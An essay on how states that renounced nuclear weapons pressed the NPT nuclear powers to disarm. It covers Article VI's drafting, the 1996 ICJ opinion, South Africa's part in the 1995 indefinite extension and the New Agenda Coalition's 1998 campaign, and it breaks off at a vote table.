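# How states that gave up nuclear weapons pressed the nuclear powers to disarm, and whether states without frontier AI would do the same

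## The disarmament promise and the states that renounced nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may have nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970, and it now has 191 member states. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, already had nuclear weapons when they joined. The others promised never to acquire any, and the five agreed to negotiate disarmament. Four more states have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

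More than half a century later, the five still have their arsenals. Some of the most persistent complaints come from states that once had a bomb, worked on one, or renounced the option early. Since the 1990s, they have cited that history to argue that they kept their side of the bargain and the five should now keep theirs. How much this argument can achieve is mainly a question about nuclear diplomacy, but the answer also bears on frontier AI (the most capable general AI models and the means to build them), which only a few states and companies have.

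### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All others join as non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise in Article II not to make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they divert no nuclear material from peaceful uses. The nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. Article IV confirms every party's right to civil nuclear energy and commits those with the technology to help the rest.

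The disarmament promise is in Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is a single sentence. Each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards stopping the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and towards nuclear disarmament. The parties must also negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would cover conventional forces too, under "strict and effective international control".

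Inspectors can catch a state breaking its Article II promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but no one can say exactly when a state has broken the Article VI promise to pursue disarmament, because that article sets no deadline and lists no specific steps.

### Why Article VI has no deadline

In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament committee in Geneva. The drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. The next month, Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed an article calling on the nuclear powers to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" toward specific goals, including a ban on tests, an end to the production of nuclear weapons and the elimination of stockpiles.

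*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) includes American telegrams about that draft. The US delegation disliked "all speed" because other states could cite the phrase when they later reviewed the treaty to "charge nuclear powers with failure". The chief American negotiator also thought it impossible to agree on any list of measures with Moscow. His Soviet counterpart saw no harm in an article saying they would negotiate, since they would be doing so in Geneva for many years anyway. The phrase and the list were both dropped. In early 1968, Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, got the superpowers to strengthen the text slightly by adding "at an early date" and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament".

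The nuclear powers accepted even this much because they needed signatures. US officials wrote of a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status" among the states they were asking to sign. But those states did not hold out for more. According to *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015), India and Sweden had wanted a package in which the non-nuclear states' promise depended on specific disarmament measures. Washington, London and Moscow replied that this would make any treaty impossible. Castañeda agreed with them, and called his own article an "imperfect obligation". Sweden gave way, but India refused to sign. Harries argues that states settled for less because, for most countries most of the time, the treaty's unfairness was a smaller threat than a world with many more nuclear powers. The nuclear-weapon states could see this too, and their knowing it has weakened every later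 demand on them.

The non-nuclear states did get two procedural concessions. One was a conference every five years to review how the parties were carrying out the treaty. British officials promoted this to West Germany as a chance to "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear states. Myrdal asked what would follow if a review found the record unsatisfactory, and nobody had an answer. Sweden tried and failed to make stalled disarmament a ground for leaving the treaty. The other concession was that the treaty would run for 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. That gave them one real choice, in 1995, when South Africa helped to make the treaty permanent.

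### The Court's reading in 1996

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the UN's court in The Hague whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice (1996) answered on 8 July 1996, finding by eleven votes to three that existing law contained no comprehensive ban. It also held, by seven votes to seven with the president's casting vote, that using the weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

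The judges also addressed an issue the Assembly had not asked about. They declared unanimously, with nationals of all five nuclear-weapon states on the bench, that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations "to a conclusion". The Court reasoned that Article VI imposes more than a duty of conduct, which a state meets by trying. It held that the parties have a duty to achieve a result, namely disarmament itself, through negotiation.

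Critics of this reading reply that Article VI requires only negotiations in good faith, and no particular step. The drafting history gives them fair support, since even Sweden conceded in February 1968 that a duty to *reach* agreements would "hardly be feasible in legal terms". A later legal study, *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, considers the duty's exact scope uncertain. The Court also addressed the duty to all 182 states then in the treaty, so a nuclear-weapon state can answer that every member is responsible. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) also describes an advisory opinion as legal advice to the body that asked for it, not a settlement of a dispute between states, so campaigners gained a useful sentence to quote but no way to enforce it.

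### Deterrence

The Court did not find a general ban partly because so many states still relied on deterrence. A state deters an attack by threatening retaliation so damaging that the attack is not worth making. Nuclear deterrence works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike and the enemy believes the government would use them. A government that relies on it therefore has a standing reason to keep its arsenal modern and to refuse to rule out using it. Such governments told the Court that nuclear weapons had gone unused since 1945 only because the circumstances that might justify their use had not arisen. The Court declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

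Deterrence also matters to umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's. Harries notes that in the 1960s West Germany and Japan both demanded a commitment to disarmament while bargaining with Washington over the nuclear protection they would get. He sees the same tension in NATO today.

The hardest obstacle for the states that renounced nuclear weapons is that the United States keeps its own because of Russia and China, regardless of what Ireland or South Africa has given up.

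### Who gave up what

South Africa's white-minority government built six nuclear bombs, began dismantling them in 1989, and joined the NPT in 1991. According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a chapter on the foreign pressure on Pretoria, South Africa is the only country to have made a nuclear arsenal and destroyed all of it. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. South Africa disarmed because the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and its leaders did not want to pass the bombs to Nelson Mandela and the African National Congress. Mandela's government later received credit for the disarmament, although the previous government had made the decision.

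Sweden and Brazil stopped short of building a weapon. Swedish scientists began research after 1945, and Siracusa, in *Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime*, counts Sweden among the top prospects for acquiring nuclear weapons in the 1950s. It gave up the option by signing the NPT in 1968. Brazil objected to the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty and an obstacle to "peaceful nuclear explosive devices", according to American documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Its armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme from the late 1970s, civilian governments ended it around 1990, and Brazil joined the NPT only in 1998. States' votes when the General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968 did not predict what they would do later. The IAEA's list of the votes shows that Brazil abstained and that South Africa, which later built nuclear weapons,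 voted in favour.

Egypt considered building a bomb in the 1960s, with Israel's reactor at Dimona in mind. It signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981, and its main grievance ever since has been that Israel remains outside the treaty.

Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand never sought nuclear weapons, so their standing to press for disarmament has to rest on something other than having given them up. New Zealand comes closest to having made a sacrifice, because it in effect gave up the protection of American nuclear weapons. It signed the South Pacific's nuclear-free-zone treaty in 1985 and lost the American security guarantee for turning away American warships that might be carrying nuclear weapons. It wrote the policy into law in 1987.

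Mexico renounced nuclear weapons before it demanded that the nuclear powers disarm. It took a central part in negotiating the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and which the region's governments adopted unanimously in Mexico City on 12 February 1967 (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, 1967). Castañeda presented Mexico's disarmament article in Geneva seven months later. The American and Soviet negotiators spoke warmly of Mexico's wish to help, but the telegrams contain far more about the votes they expected Mexico's amendments to bring in. Mexico's goodwill got it a hearing, but the superpowers probably agreed to a disarmament article because they needed signatures.

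Ireland had no nuclear industry. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the United Nations that states with nuclear weapons agree not to pass them on and that other states agree not to acquire them. The US State Department called the idea "potentially dangerous" and gave six reasons to oppose it, according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. NATO was then discussing how to share American nuclear weapons among its members, and Aiken's pact threatened those plans. He settled for a vote on one paragraph about the danger of further spread, which passed by 37 votes to none with 44 abstentions, and withdrew the rest, as he confirmed to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Disarmament*, 1959).

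Aiken brought Ireland's resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons back to the UN General Assembly every autumn. It passed by 68 votes to none with 12 abstentions in 1959, and by 68 to none with 26 abstentions in 1960, according to *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament* by Dorr, the most junior member of Ireland's 1961 delegation. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly adopted the strongest version, which called for a permanent international agreement, with no opposition. Critics in Dublin had complained that "a tiny country" should leave such matters to the great powers. The historian Mervyn O'Driscoll, in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, attributes the breakthrough to Aiken's persistence and to the arrival of a Kennedy administration willing to overrule its NATO allies.

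Aiken told the delegates in 1961 that it was much easier to stop nuclear weapons spreading than to make their owners give them up, and his resolution left existing arsenals alone. India's representative noticed this and put on record that a vote in favour did not mean accepting that the nuclear powers could go on making weapons. Ireland won the nuclear powers' support for the resolution, which required rather little of them.

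### Consensus and majority

The events of 1961 also illustrate a choice that the renouncing states have faced ever since, between working by consensus and voting by majority. A consensus forum adopts a text only if no member objects, so the text has every member's assent, but any member can block it. A majority forum can adopt a text over the objections of powerful states, but those states may then ignore it.

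Ireland sought universal agreement on its resolution. Ronan (1961) writes in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a confidential report to Dublin, that France would have abstained in any vote. The Irish therefore suggested adoption by acclamation, without a count, and the French reluctantly let it through. Dorr remembers the outcome as fully unanimous, which seems a little generous. At the same session, Sweden accepted a divided vote on its own resolution, which concerned whether non-nuclear countries would pledge neither to make nuclear weapons nor to host an ally's. The United States, Britain and France voted against it in committee, but it carried by 57 votes to 12. The Irish text, however, became the outline of the NPT.

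NPT Review Conferences work by consensus. The most recent, in May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports. The non-nuclear states cannot outvote the five to tighten Article VI, because any amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. The 1995 decision on how long the treaty would last was an exception, because it required only a simple majority of the parties. Disarmament resolutions easily win majorities in the General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. The Court said only that they can sometimes be evidence that a legal rule exists or is emerging.

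### The claim

In both kinds of forum, the renouncing states have relied on the idea that a state that gave something up can demand more of those that did not. This claimed standing, called renouncer status here, works through moral leadership, meaning influence that rests on a state's own conduct and not on power to reward or punish. There is a decent case for it, because the NPT is an exchange and the non-nuclear side has kept its part. A government that has dismantled its own bombs is also hard to dismiss as naive or hypocritical when it asks others to do the same.

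The case against it is that these states acted mostly for their own reasons and got something in return, above all neighbours without the bomb. They have also already kept their promise, so unless they are willing to go back on it, they have nothing left to withhold. Harries adds that some of the governments that pressed hardest for disarmament in the 1960s, most obviously India's, wanted to keep a nuclear option for themselves.

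If having given up nuclear weapons itself increases a state's influence, South Africa, which dismantled six bombs, should be able to win more disarmament concessions from the nuclear-weapon states than Ireland, which never had a bomb.

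## South Africa and the permanent extension of the NPT in 1995

The NPT's first 25 years ended in 1995, and its members met in New York from 17 April to 12 May to decide how long it should continue. Article X allowed them to extend it indefinitely, for a series of fixed periods, or for a single fixed period, after which it would expire. A decision required a majority of about 90 votes, and the five nuclear-weapon states, which badly wanted the treaty to survive, had no veto.

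In the 1960s both superpowers wanted a permanent treaty, as Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland recount in *A subtle call to greatness* (2025). They backed down because Switzerland and others would not commit themselves permanently without firmer guarantees of disarmament. The time limit meant that the nuclear powers would eventually have to ask for more time, and the others could then demand something in return. If the 1995 conference broke up without a decision, the treaty's legal force would be in doubt, but Thomas Graham, who ran the US campaign for extension, had argued since 1989 that the treaty would continue until the members agreed otherwise.

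The United States, Russia and their allies wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely. According to Morojele (1995) in *A Crisis of Identity*, one of their reasons was that a permanent treaty would leave little room for benchmarks on disarmament. Much of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, opposed this but could not agree on an alternative. Indonesia proposed renewable 25-year periods, Nigeria a single fixed period, and Venezuela five years.

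The United States also worked to raise turnout, since an absent member in effect counted as a vote against. According to Craig and colleagues, American officials had the conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states keep diplomats, and the US Department of Energy paid to fly in a delegate from Palau. The conference drew 174 states, up from 84 at the 1990 review.

### A plan for renewal, and its reversal

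South Africa's diplomats spent the months before the conference preparing to oppose indefinite extension. *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) reconstructs their plan from declassified files and interviews. The plan grew out of a December 1994 opinion by government lawyers on the Article X options. They reasoned that if the treaty ran for a series of fixed periods, at the end of each it would either continue unless the members voted to stop it, or lapse unless they voted to renew it. They thought that a vote to renew fitted the treaty better.

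Delegates called these versions the "red light" and the "green light". Under a red light, critics of the nuclear powers would need a majority of about 90 votes to end the treaty, whereas under a green light the nuclear powers would need that majority each time to keep the treaty in force.

Peter Goosen, the diplomat who led South Africa's work on the treaty, chose the green light option. In a memorandum of February 1995 he advised his colleagues to argue for it privately and let others deduce the position, so that South Africa could later act as broker. He assumed that most countries would ask for five-year periods and that the United States would refuse anything under 25 years, at which point South Africa would propose 15. With foreigners, Goosen spoke of extending the treaty "perpetually", which the Americans and Canadians took to mean indefinitely. The sub-directorate behind this clever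 plan had five officials, none of whom had ever attended an NPT review. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, never formally approved it.

On 1 April, Goosen and his colleague Jean du Preez presented the options to Thabo Mbeki, Nelson Mandela's deputy president. Du Preez described the meeting 31 years later (du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*). Nzo preferred a limited extension. His adviser Abdul Minty, who had campaigned for decades against apartheid and its bomb, wanted a single fixed period, in line with the Non-Aligned Movement. Minty has since said that he favoured indefinite extension, but only days before the meeting, after a trip to Cairo with Minty, Nzo had publicly called for a limited period. Mbeki overruled them all and decided that South Africa would support indefinite extension without conditions and propose a set of principles to go with it.

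### How much American pressure mattered

American pressure is the obvious explanation for South Africa's support for permanent extension. Bill Clinton wrote to Mandela in February, as did Colin Powell, the recently retired head of the US armed forces. A participant later recalled that when Mbeki visited Washington at the start of March, Clinton told him that permanent renewal was "my top foreign policy priority". Morojele reports that commentators in South Africa soon claimed that Washington had made its support for South African membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that control nuclear exports, conditional on support for the treaty. They also claimed that Washington had hinted in a diplomatic note in March that a negative vote would damage relations, and that a billion-dollar World Bank loan was the reward for South Africa's support.

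Lyman, the US ambassador in Pretoria, denied nearly all of this at the time. In *The Real Story of the NPT Negotiations* (1995), he writes that his government communicated "with great intensity" but made no threats, and that South Africa had joined the suppliers' group before it settled its position on the treaty. South Africa attended the group's March meeting as a participant, which supports his account of the timing. His claim that diplomats rarely use such tactics is harder to believe. Craig and colleagues report that just before the conference the US secretary of state pointedly recalled the American aid that had saved Mexico's economy from collapse, and that Venezuela's ambassador resigned when his government, under pressure, dropped its opposition. They argue that South Africa needed foreign investment too badly to defy the only remaining superpower.

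Onderco and Van Wyk think pressure explains only part of what happened. The United States lobbied seventy other countries in similar terms, and the South African officials it lobbied kept planning for renewable periods. Mbeki made the change, and nobody has found minutes of the meeting or secured an interview with him. Onderco and Van Wyk guess that he weighed both relations with Washington and his government's commitment to human rights.

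Du Preez is more certain. He recalls Mbeki comparing freedom from nuclear annihilation to a basic human right, and says that conversations with South African and American colleagues over the years gave him no evidence that pressure swayed Mbeki. His account carries a lot of weight because he was in the room, but he was less sure eight years earlier, in Onderco's *Oral History Interview with Jean duPreez* (2018). There he rejected the idea that Mbeki acted because Clinton had asked, but said he did not know whether Mbeki had promised anything in Washington. He thought it "quite possible" that Mbeki arrived already looking for a way to support indefinite extension. He also said his department had favoured no particular option, until Onderco showed him his own memorandum recommending the green light.

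*Letter, Thabo Mbeki to Al Gore* (Mbeki, 1995) is slight evidence against a secret deal. In it, Mbeki thanks Vice President Gore for a letter of 4 April that discussed South Africa's paper on renewable periods. Gore would hardly have needed to raise that paper if Mbeki had already agreed to a deal with him in March.

Even du Preez accepts that the American letters led to the 1 April meeting. They reached him because Mbeki's office did not know what the conference was about, and he used them to get the meeting called. Without them, the diplomats might well have taken the green light to New York by default. So American pressure probably put the question in front of Mbeki, who knew what answer Washington wanted and had his own reasons for giving it, but the set of principles was South Africa's idea.

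### The package

Mbeki gave Goosen and du Preez one night to write the principles. They went through the treaty article by article and came up with eight. Goosen could also draw on a 1993 conversation over a pool table, in which the Canadian diplomat Sven Jurschewsky had told him that Canada wanted indefinite extension along with serious concessions from the nuclear-weapon states.

Nzo presented the result on 19 April. Nzo (1995), in *Statement by the Foreign Minister of The Republic of South Africa*, supports indefinite extension "in principle" and rejects both conditions and a fixed term, because either could end the treaty. He also opposes deciding by a bare majority, which would weaken the commitment of the states that lost. His eight principles were:

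- a renewed commitment to non-proliferation
- stronger IAEA inspections
- access to peaceful nuclear technology
- progress on a treaty to stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons
- cuts in nuclear arsenals
- a complete ban on nuclear tests
- regional nuclear-weapon-free zones
- binding promises not to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons

Members would renew their commitment to the principles at every review and use them as a "yardstick" for what each had achieved. Nzo also suggested a committee that would meet between Review Conferences.

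The speech caused a stir because it publicly split the Non-Aligned Movement. At a meeting of the movement just before the conference, South Africa had failed to win over its fellow members, but it and Benin had blocked a common position against indefinite extension. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat presiding over the conference, asked the South Africans to write the first draft of the principles and took it to a private group of about 25 delegations. Gore, who met only the South African and Egyptian delegations in New York, told his diplomats to work closely with them. The group agreed on a text on 3 May, after 11 versions, and the conference adopted the package without a vote on 11 May.

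The package had three parts, and a resolution on the Middle East went with it.

Decision 1 strengthened the review process. Until then, preparatory meetings had dealt mostly with procedure. The NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) decided that from 1997 these meetings would normally last ten working days in each of the three years before a review conference, and would discuss how to promote "the full implementation of the Treaty". Goosen later said that other countries had contributed more to this text than to the principles.

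Decision 2 contained the Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament. It kept all eight South African points and added a ninth on bringing the remaining states into the treaty. On disarmament, it called for a test ban, a ban on producing material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals worldwide, with elimination as the ultimate goal.

Decision 3 extended the treaty indefinitely.

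The Middle East resolution began as a text drafted by fourteen Arab states to put pressure on Israel over its nuclear weapons. The United States and Egypt negotiated a milder version, which the United States, Russia and Britain formally proposed, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. It endorsed a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Although the resolution was separate from the three decisions, many states have treated it as part of the deal for extension, and Minty told Onderco in *Oral History Interview with Abdul Minty* (2017) that the decisions were interlinked. Egypt, which had never built a bomb, got its own resolution, probably because the United States wanted Arab states to accept extension.

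Dismantling its bombs helped South Africa get a hearing. Dhanapala praised the country for it in his opening statement, and Minty recalled bringing it up in the private group, where he asked whether the nuclear powers would have preferred South Africa to keep its weapons. Van Wyk (2014), in *South Africa's Nuclear Diplomacy Since the Termination of Its Nuclear Weapons Programme*, argues that this record gave the country real power to persuade. But its effect is hard to separate from South Africa's other advantages that spring. The country had Mandela, and it was a non-aligned state willing to support the American position, which made it much more useful to Washington than another ally would have been. The dismantling gave South Africa little influence among the non-aligned states themselves. Du Preez says it had joined the movement too recently to have any influence there.

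### What the non-nuclear states gave up

Miguel Marín-Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who led the non-aligned supporters of disarmament, said that the world had "squandered a unique opportunity". Craig and colleagues agree, arguing that the non-nuclear states gave up their only leverage for promises that were not legally binding, and that the package mainly let the losing side save face. Frank Barnaby, a former director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, complained in India Environment Portal's *Nuked into submission* that the result legitimised the possession of nuclear weapons indefinitely.

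Mbeki understood what he was being asked to give up, and told Gore that many countries wanted to keep "the leverage which periodic review and extension of the Treaty provides". Minty (1995), in *The South African concept on nukes*, explains that opponents of indefinite extension hoped to extract concessions each time the treaty came up for renewal. Some evidence suggests that this could work. As the 1995 deadline approached, Clinton moved to strengthen the UN's security guarantees to non-nuclear states and pressed ahead with the test ban, and Lyman presented both as responses to requests from South Africa and others. But these concessions required fairly little sacrifice, since by then the major nuclear powers had enough data from past tests to manage without further testing for years.

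A green light would have given the non-nuclear states a vote like this every 15 or 25 years. To use that vote as leverage, they would have had to threaten to let the treaty lapse, and the treaty protected them from their own neighbours. Minty writes that no government seriously suggested letting that happen. The threat was therefore weak, though perhaps not empty, because a government that needs 90 votes may make concessions to get them even if it doubts that the other side would let the treaty lapse.

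Defenders of permanence also point to the risks of a renewal date. Minty worried most that some governments would treat the date as the day they became free to build a bomb, and would prepare for it. Lyman argued that the treaty allowed only one further extension, so it would stop operating after the first period until its members ratified it again, which could take years. He added that South Africa's lawyers had reached the same conclusion. But in Onderco and Van Wyk's account of the legal opinion, the lawyers found that successive periods with a vote between them were consistent with Article X.

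Du Preez concedes that permanence eroded the leverage in Article X, but asks what would have happened otherwise. With 25-year periods, the first renewal would have been up to the Review Conference due in 2020, which met in 2022 and failed. He doubts that it could have agreed to renew the treaty. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2022 conference needed consensus, while a renewal would have needed only a majority. With the 15-year periods in his own memorandum, the first vote would have come in 2010, when the Review Conference went well. Still, renewing the treaty over the objections of 80 members would have been a poor outcome, as Nzo had warned.

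In the 2018 interview he argued, more persuasively, that the United States and Canada, which had collected signatures for indefinite extension in 1995, would have applied the same pressure at every renewal and got the same result. That may well be true of 2010, but it is less obvious for the 2020s if Craig and colleagues are right that the United States won in 1995 because reluctant states had no rival power to turn to. They admit that nobody can know whether a harder line would have produced more disarmament, since the non-nuclear states abandoned it before testing it fully.

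South Africa probably could not have preserved the non-nuclear states' leverage by itself. Two weeks before the conference, German diplomats counted 101 states firmly in favour of indefinite extension and 12 leaning towards it. Canada later claimed 103 signatures. Du Preez doubts these figures because many non-aligned signatories had no instructions from their capitals, and two campaign groups that reviewed the speeches found only 63 to 73 states in favour of unconditional extension. The margin was thin enough for a determined opponent to try to overturn it. But Onderco and Van Wyk conclude that the treaty would probably have become permanent even if South Africa had opposed it, though after a bitter fight and perhaps without any statement of principles. If they are right, South Africa got something in return for a concession that the non-nuclear states were about to make anyway.

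South Africa could have asked for more. Mbeki's government decided on 1 April that the principles were not a condition of its support, told Gore so in a letter dated 10 April, and offered to lobby other African and non-aligned states for indefinite extension once Gore had replied. All this happened before negotiations on the principles had begun. Mbeki argued against conditions because the treaty might end if they were not met. That is a good reason not to write conditions into the treaty, but South Africa could still have withheld its own support until it had seen a stronger text. For much the same reason, Goosen's February memorandum had advised against revealing the country's position too early.

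South Africa benefited from the conference. It rejoined the governing board of the IAEA that year, and Morojele expected trade deals and perhaps a permanent seat on a reformed UN Security Council to follow. The conference achieved less on disarmament. When Switzerland gave up its old insistence on a time limit in 1995, it said it expected treaties banning nuclear tests and the production of weapons material to be in force by 2000, along with an agreed timetable for cutting arsenals. None of this had happened by 2024. Minty, who led South Africa's delegations to most of the later reviews, told Onderco that he had expected each review to build on the one before, and that the major powers "were really not interested in making that kind of progress".

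## The New Agenda Coalition's declaration and its first UN votes, 1998 to 1999

The NPT's strengthened review process ran into trouble almost immediately. *UN First Committee Condemns Nuclear Testing, Backs Fissban Negotiations* (1998), a report in the Acronym Institute's journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, describes the preparatory meeting of April 1998 as "disastrous". According to the delegate from India, which was not a party to the treaty, non-nuclear members had tried and failed at the meeting to get an unequivocal commitment to disarmament from the five nuclear-weapon states. In May, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

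On 9 June 1998, the foreign ministers of Ireland, Sweden, Slovenia, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt, South Africa and New Zealand issued the New Agenda Coalition's joint declaration, *Towards a Nuclear-Weapons-Free World* (1998), from their eight capitals. India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests the month before drew attention to it, but the coalition had begun before the tests, according to Green (2000), in *A Fast Track to Zero Nuclear Weapons*. NTI's *New Agenda Coalition* traces it to the dispute over extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Sweden's disarmament ambassador wrote that many states felt the promises made in exchange for the treaty's permanent extension had largely gone unkept (Salander (2000), in *Must it get worse before it gets better?*).

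The eight states were an unusual mix. Egypt and South Africa belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, Ireland and Sweden belonged to the European Union, and Slovenia hoped to join both the EU and NATO. UN disarmament votes usually split along bloc lines, which made them easy for the nuclear powers to ignore. Green adds that all eight had renounced nuclear weapons and had good relations with the nuclear-weapon states.

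### What the ministers asked for

The declaration's full text is in a letter to the UN Secretary-General from the eight countries' ambassadors (Amorim, Elaraby and colleagues (1998), in *Letter dated 9 June 1998 from the Permanent Representatives*). The ministers addressed the five nuclear-weapon states and India, Israel and Pakistan, which they called "nuclear-weapons-capable". They wanted those eight governments to commit "unequivocally" to eliminating their nuclear weapons and to immediately begin the steps and negotiations this would require.

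Article VI already obliged the five to negotiate, but the ministers asked for another promise because a government can negotiate for decades without accepting that it must give up all its nuclear weapons. They cited the World Court's 1996 opinion that the duty includes achieving disarmament. That opinion was only advisory, so they needed the governments themselves to accept the duty.

The ministers said very little about what their own countries had given up. They wrote that the vast majority of UN members had made binding promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, in the context of the nuclear-weapon states' binding promise to pursue disarmament. Any non-nuclear member of the NPT could have made this argument, because it rests on the treaty. It applied equally to South Africa, which had dismantled six bombs, and Ireland, which had never wanted one.

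They also pointed to the risk that nuclear weapons would be used, citing the Canberra Commission, an international panel of experts that the Australian government had set up and that reported in 1996. The commission thought it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them, by accident or by decision. It believed the only complete defence was to eliminate the weapons and make sure that nobody produced them again.

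Elimination would take time, the ministers accepted, and would begin with the largest arsenals. Meanwhile they proposed several interim steps:

- taking weapons off "hair-trigger" alert, so that an accident or a false alarm was less likely to lead to a launch
- removing non-strategic (short-range or battlefield) weapons from the sites where they were deployed
- a legally binding agreement among the five not to use nuclear weapons first against one another
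- binding promises not to use or threaten to use them against non-nuclear states

They asked as well for a ban on producing material for weapons, and for every state to join the NPT and the test-ban treaty.

The declaration set no deadlines, whereas the Non-Aligned Movement wanted a timetable. Salander defended the omission on the ground that the proposals had to be achievable, but it had the same drawback as the lack of deadlines in Article VI. Ware (2004), in *NATO and the New Agenda Coalition*, describes the declaration as a bridge because it offered the separate practical steps that NATO governments preferred, but tied them to complete disarmament and allowed several to be taken at once.

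### How the members handled their differences

The coalition had no constitution or secretariat and made decisions by consensus. It stayed together mainly by agreeing on one text and leaving its members free to differ on everything else. The United Nations' *First Committee 30th Meeting* (1998), the verbatim record of the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 13 November 1998, shows the members splitting evenly that morning over India's resolution on reducing nuclear danger. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa voted for it, and Ireland, New Zealand, Slovenia and Sweden voted against. Within about two hours, seven of the eight voted for the coalition's own resolution.

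The declaration had something in it for most of the coalition's members. For Egypt, it called on the three "capable" states, including Israel, to join the NPT, and it supported a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Brazil was in a slightly awkward position, because its minister had signed a text urging all remaining states to join the NPT three months before Brazil itself joined that September. The ministers wrote that the final legal basis for a nuclear-free world would need to be either one universal treaty or "a framework" of several. NTI goes too far in summarising this as a call for a Nuclear Weapons Convention, a single treaty banning the weapons. Disarmament Diplomacy notes that many delegations read the later resolution's version of the phrase as code for a convention, while some sponsors insisted this was only one interpretation.

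This wording displeased some likely supporters. Algeria abstained, partly because the resolution seemed to offer an alternative to the Non-Aligned Movement's doctrine and left out the movement's phased programme.

### From declaration to resolution

In the autumn the coalition turned its declaration into a General Assembly resolution, with more than thirty sponsors, and spent five weeks negotiating the wording. It conceded most on first use. In June the ministers had wanted a binding agreement on this, but the first draft only urged the nuclear-weapon states to explore an undertaking not to use the weapons first. After talks with NATO members and Japan, the sponsors replaced that with NATO's language about enhancing strategic stability and reviewing "strategic doctrines". The demand about battlefield weapons also changed. According to the United Nations' *Committee Also Approves Draft Resolutions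 On New Disarmament Agenda* (1998), the resolution called for less reliance on them and for negotiations on eliminating them. The sponsors kept the calls for an unequivocal commitment and for taking weapons off alert.

Britain, France and the United States still lobbied hard against the resolution. Disarmament Diplomacy reports that they sent high-level delegations to the capitals of their allies and of east European countries hoping to join NATO or the EU. It says the delegations asked these governments to vote against the resolution and hinted at unpleasant consequences if they supported it or even abstained. Green says the three countries made similar approaches to Tokyo and Canberra. Both accounts come from people who wanted the coalition to succeed, but the official record partly supports them. Canada's ambassador told the committee that "some countries" had objected that the text was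 "old-speak", gave too little credit for progress and left out the South Asian tests. Several allies that abstained then made much the same objections on their own behalf.

The three were more worried by this resolution than by those of Malaysia and Myanmar, which demanded far more but drew mostly non-aligned votes. A moderate text might attract Canada, Germany or Japan, and it would have been embarrassing for a NATO government to vote that its protectors had not kept their promises. The coalition's bargaining power in 1998 therefore came mainly from its appeal to umbrella states.

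### Why Slovenia left

The United Nations' *Revised Draft Resolution* still lists Slovenia as a sponsor, but on 13 November the committee's secretary announced that Slovenia had withdrawn as a sponsor. Its delegate gave no explanation at the meeting. Disarmament Diplomacy states that pressure from Britain, France and the United States forced Slovenia out, and Green blames NATO pressure, but neither quotes a Slovenian official.

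Slovenia had a clear motive in its wish to join NATO. Its prime minister, Drnovšek, had noted that year that NATO's Madrid Declaration named Slovenia as one of the two best-qualified candidates for the next enlargement, which he expected after the summit of April 1999. On 5 October, in a speech that NATO (1998) published, a Slovenian representative spoke of his nation's "firm and consistent determination to be a full member". Five weeks later, Slovenia abstained on the whole resolution and on two paragraphs that were voted on separately. One of these only urged states to join the NPT, and even Britain voted for it. Pressure from NATO members is by far the most likely explanation, though exactly what they said to the Slovenian government remains unknown.

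### The votes

The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all UN members, voted on the resolution before the full Assembly did. The United Nations' *Adopts 48 Resolutions, 1 Decision, On Wide Range of Disarmament, International Security* (1998) gives the Assembly's vote counts for 1998, and Green gives the committee's for 1999.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | NATO members |
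|---|---|---|---|---|
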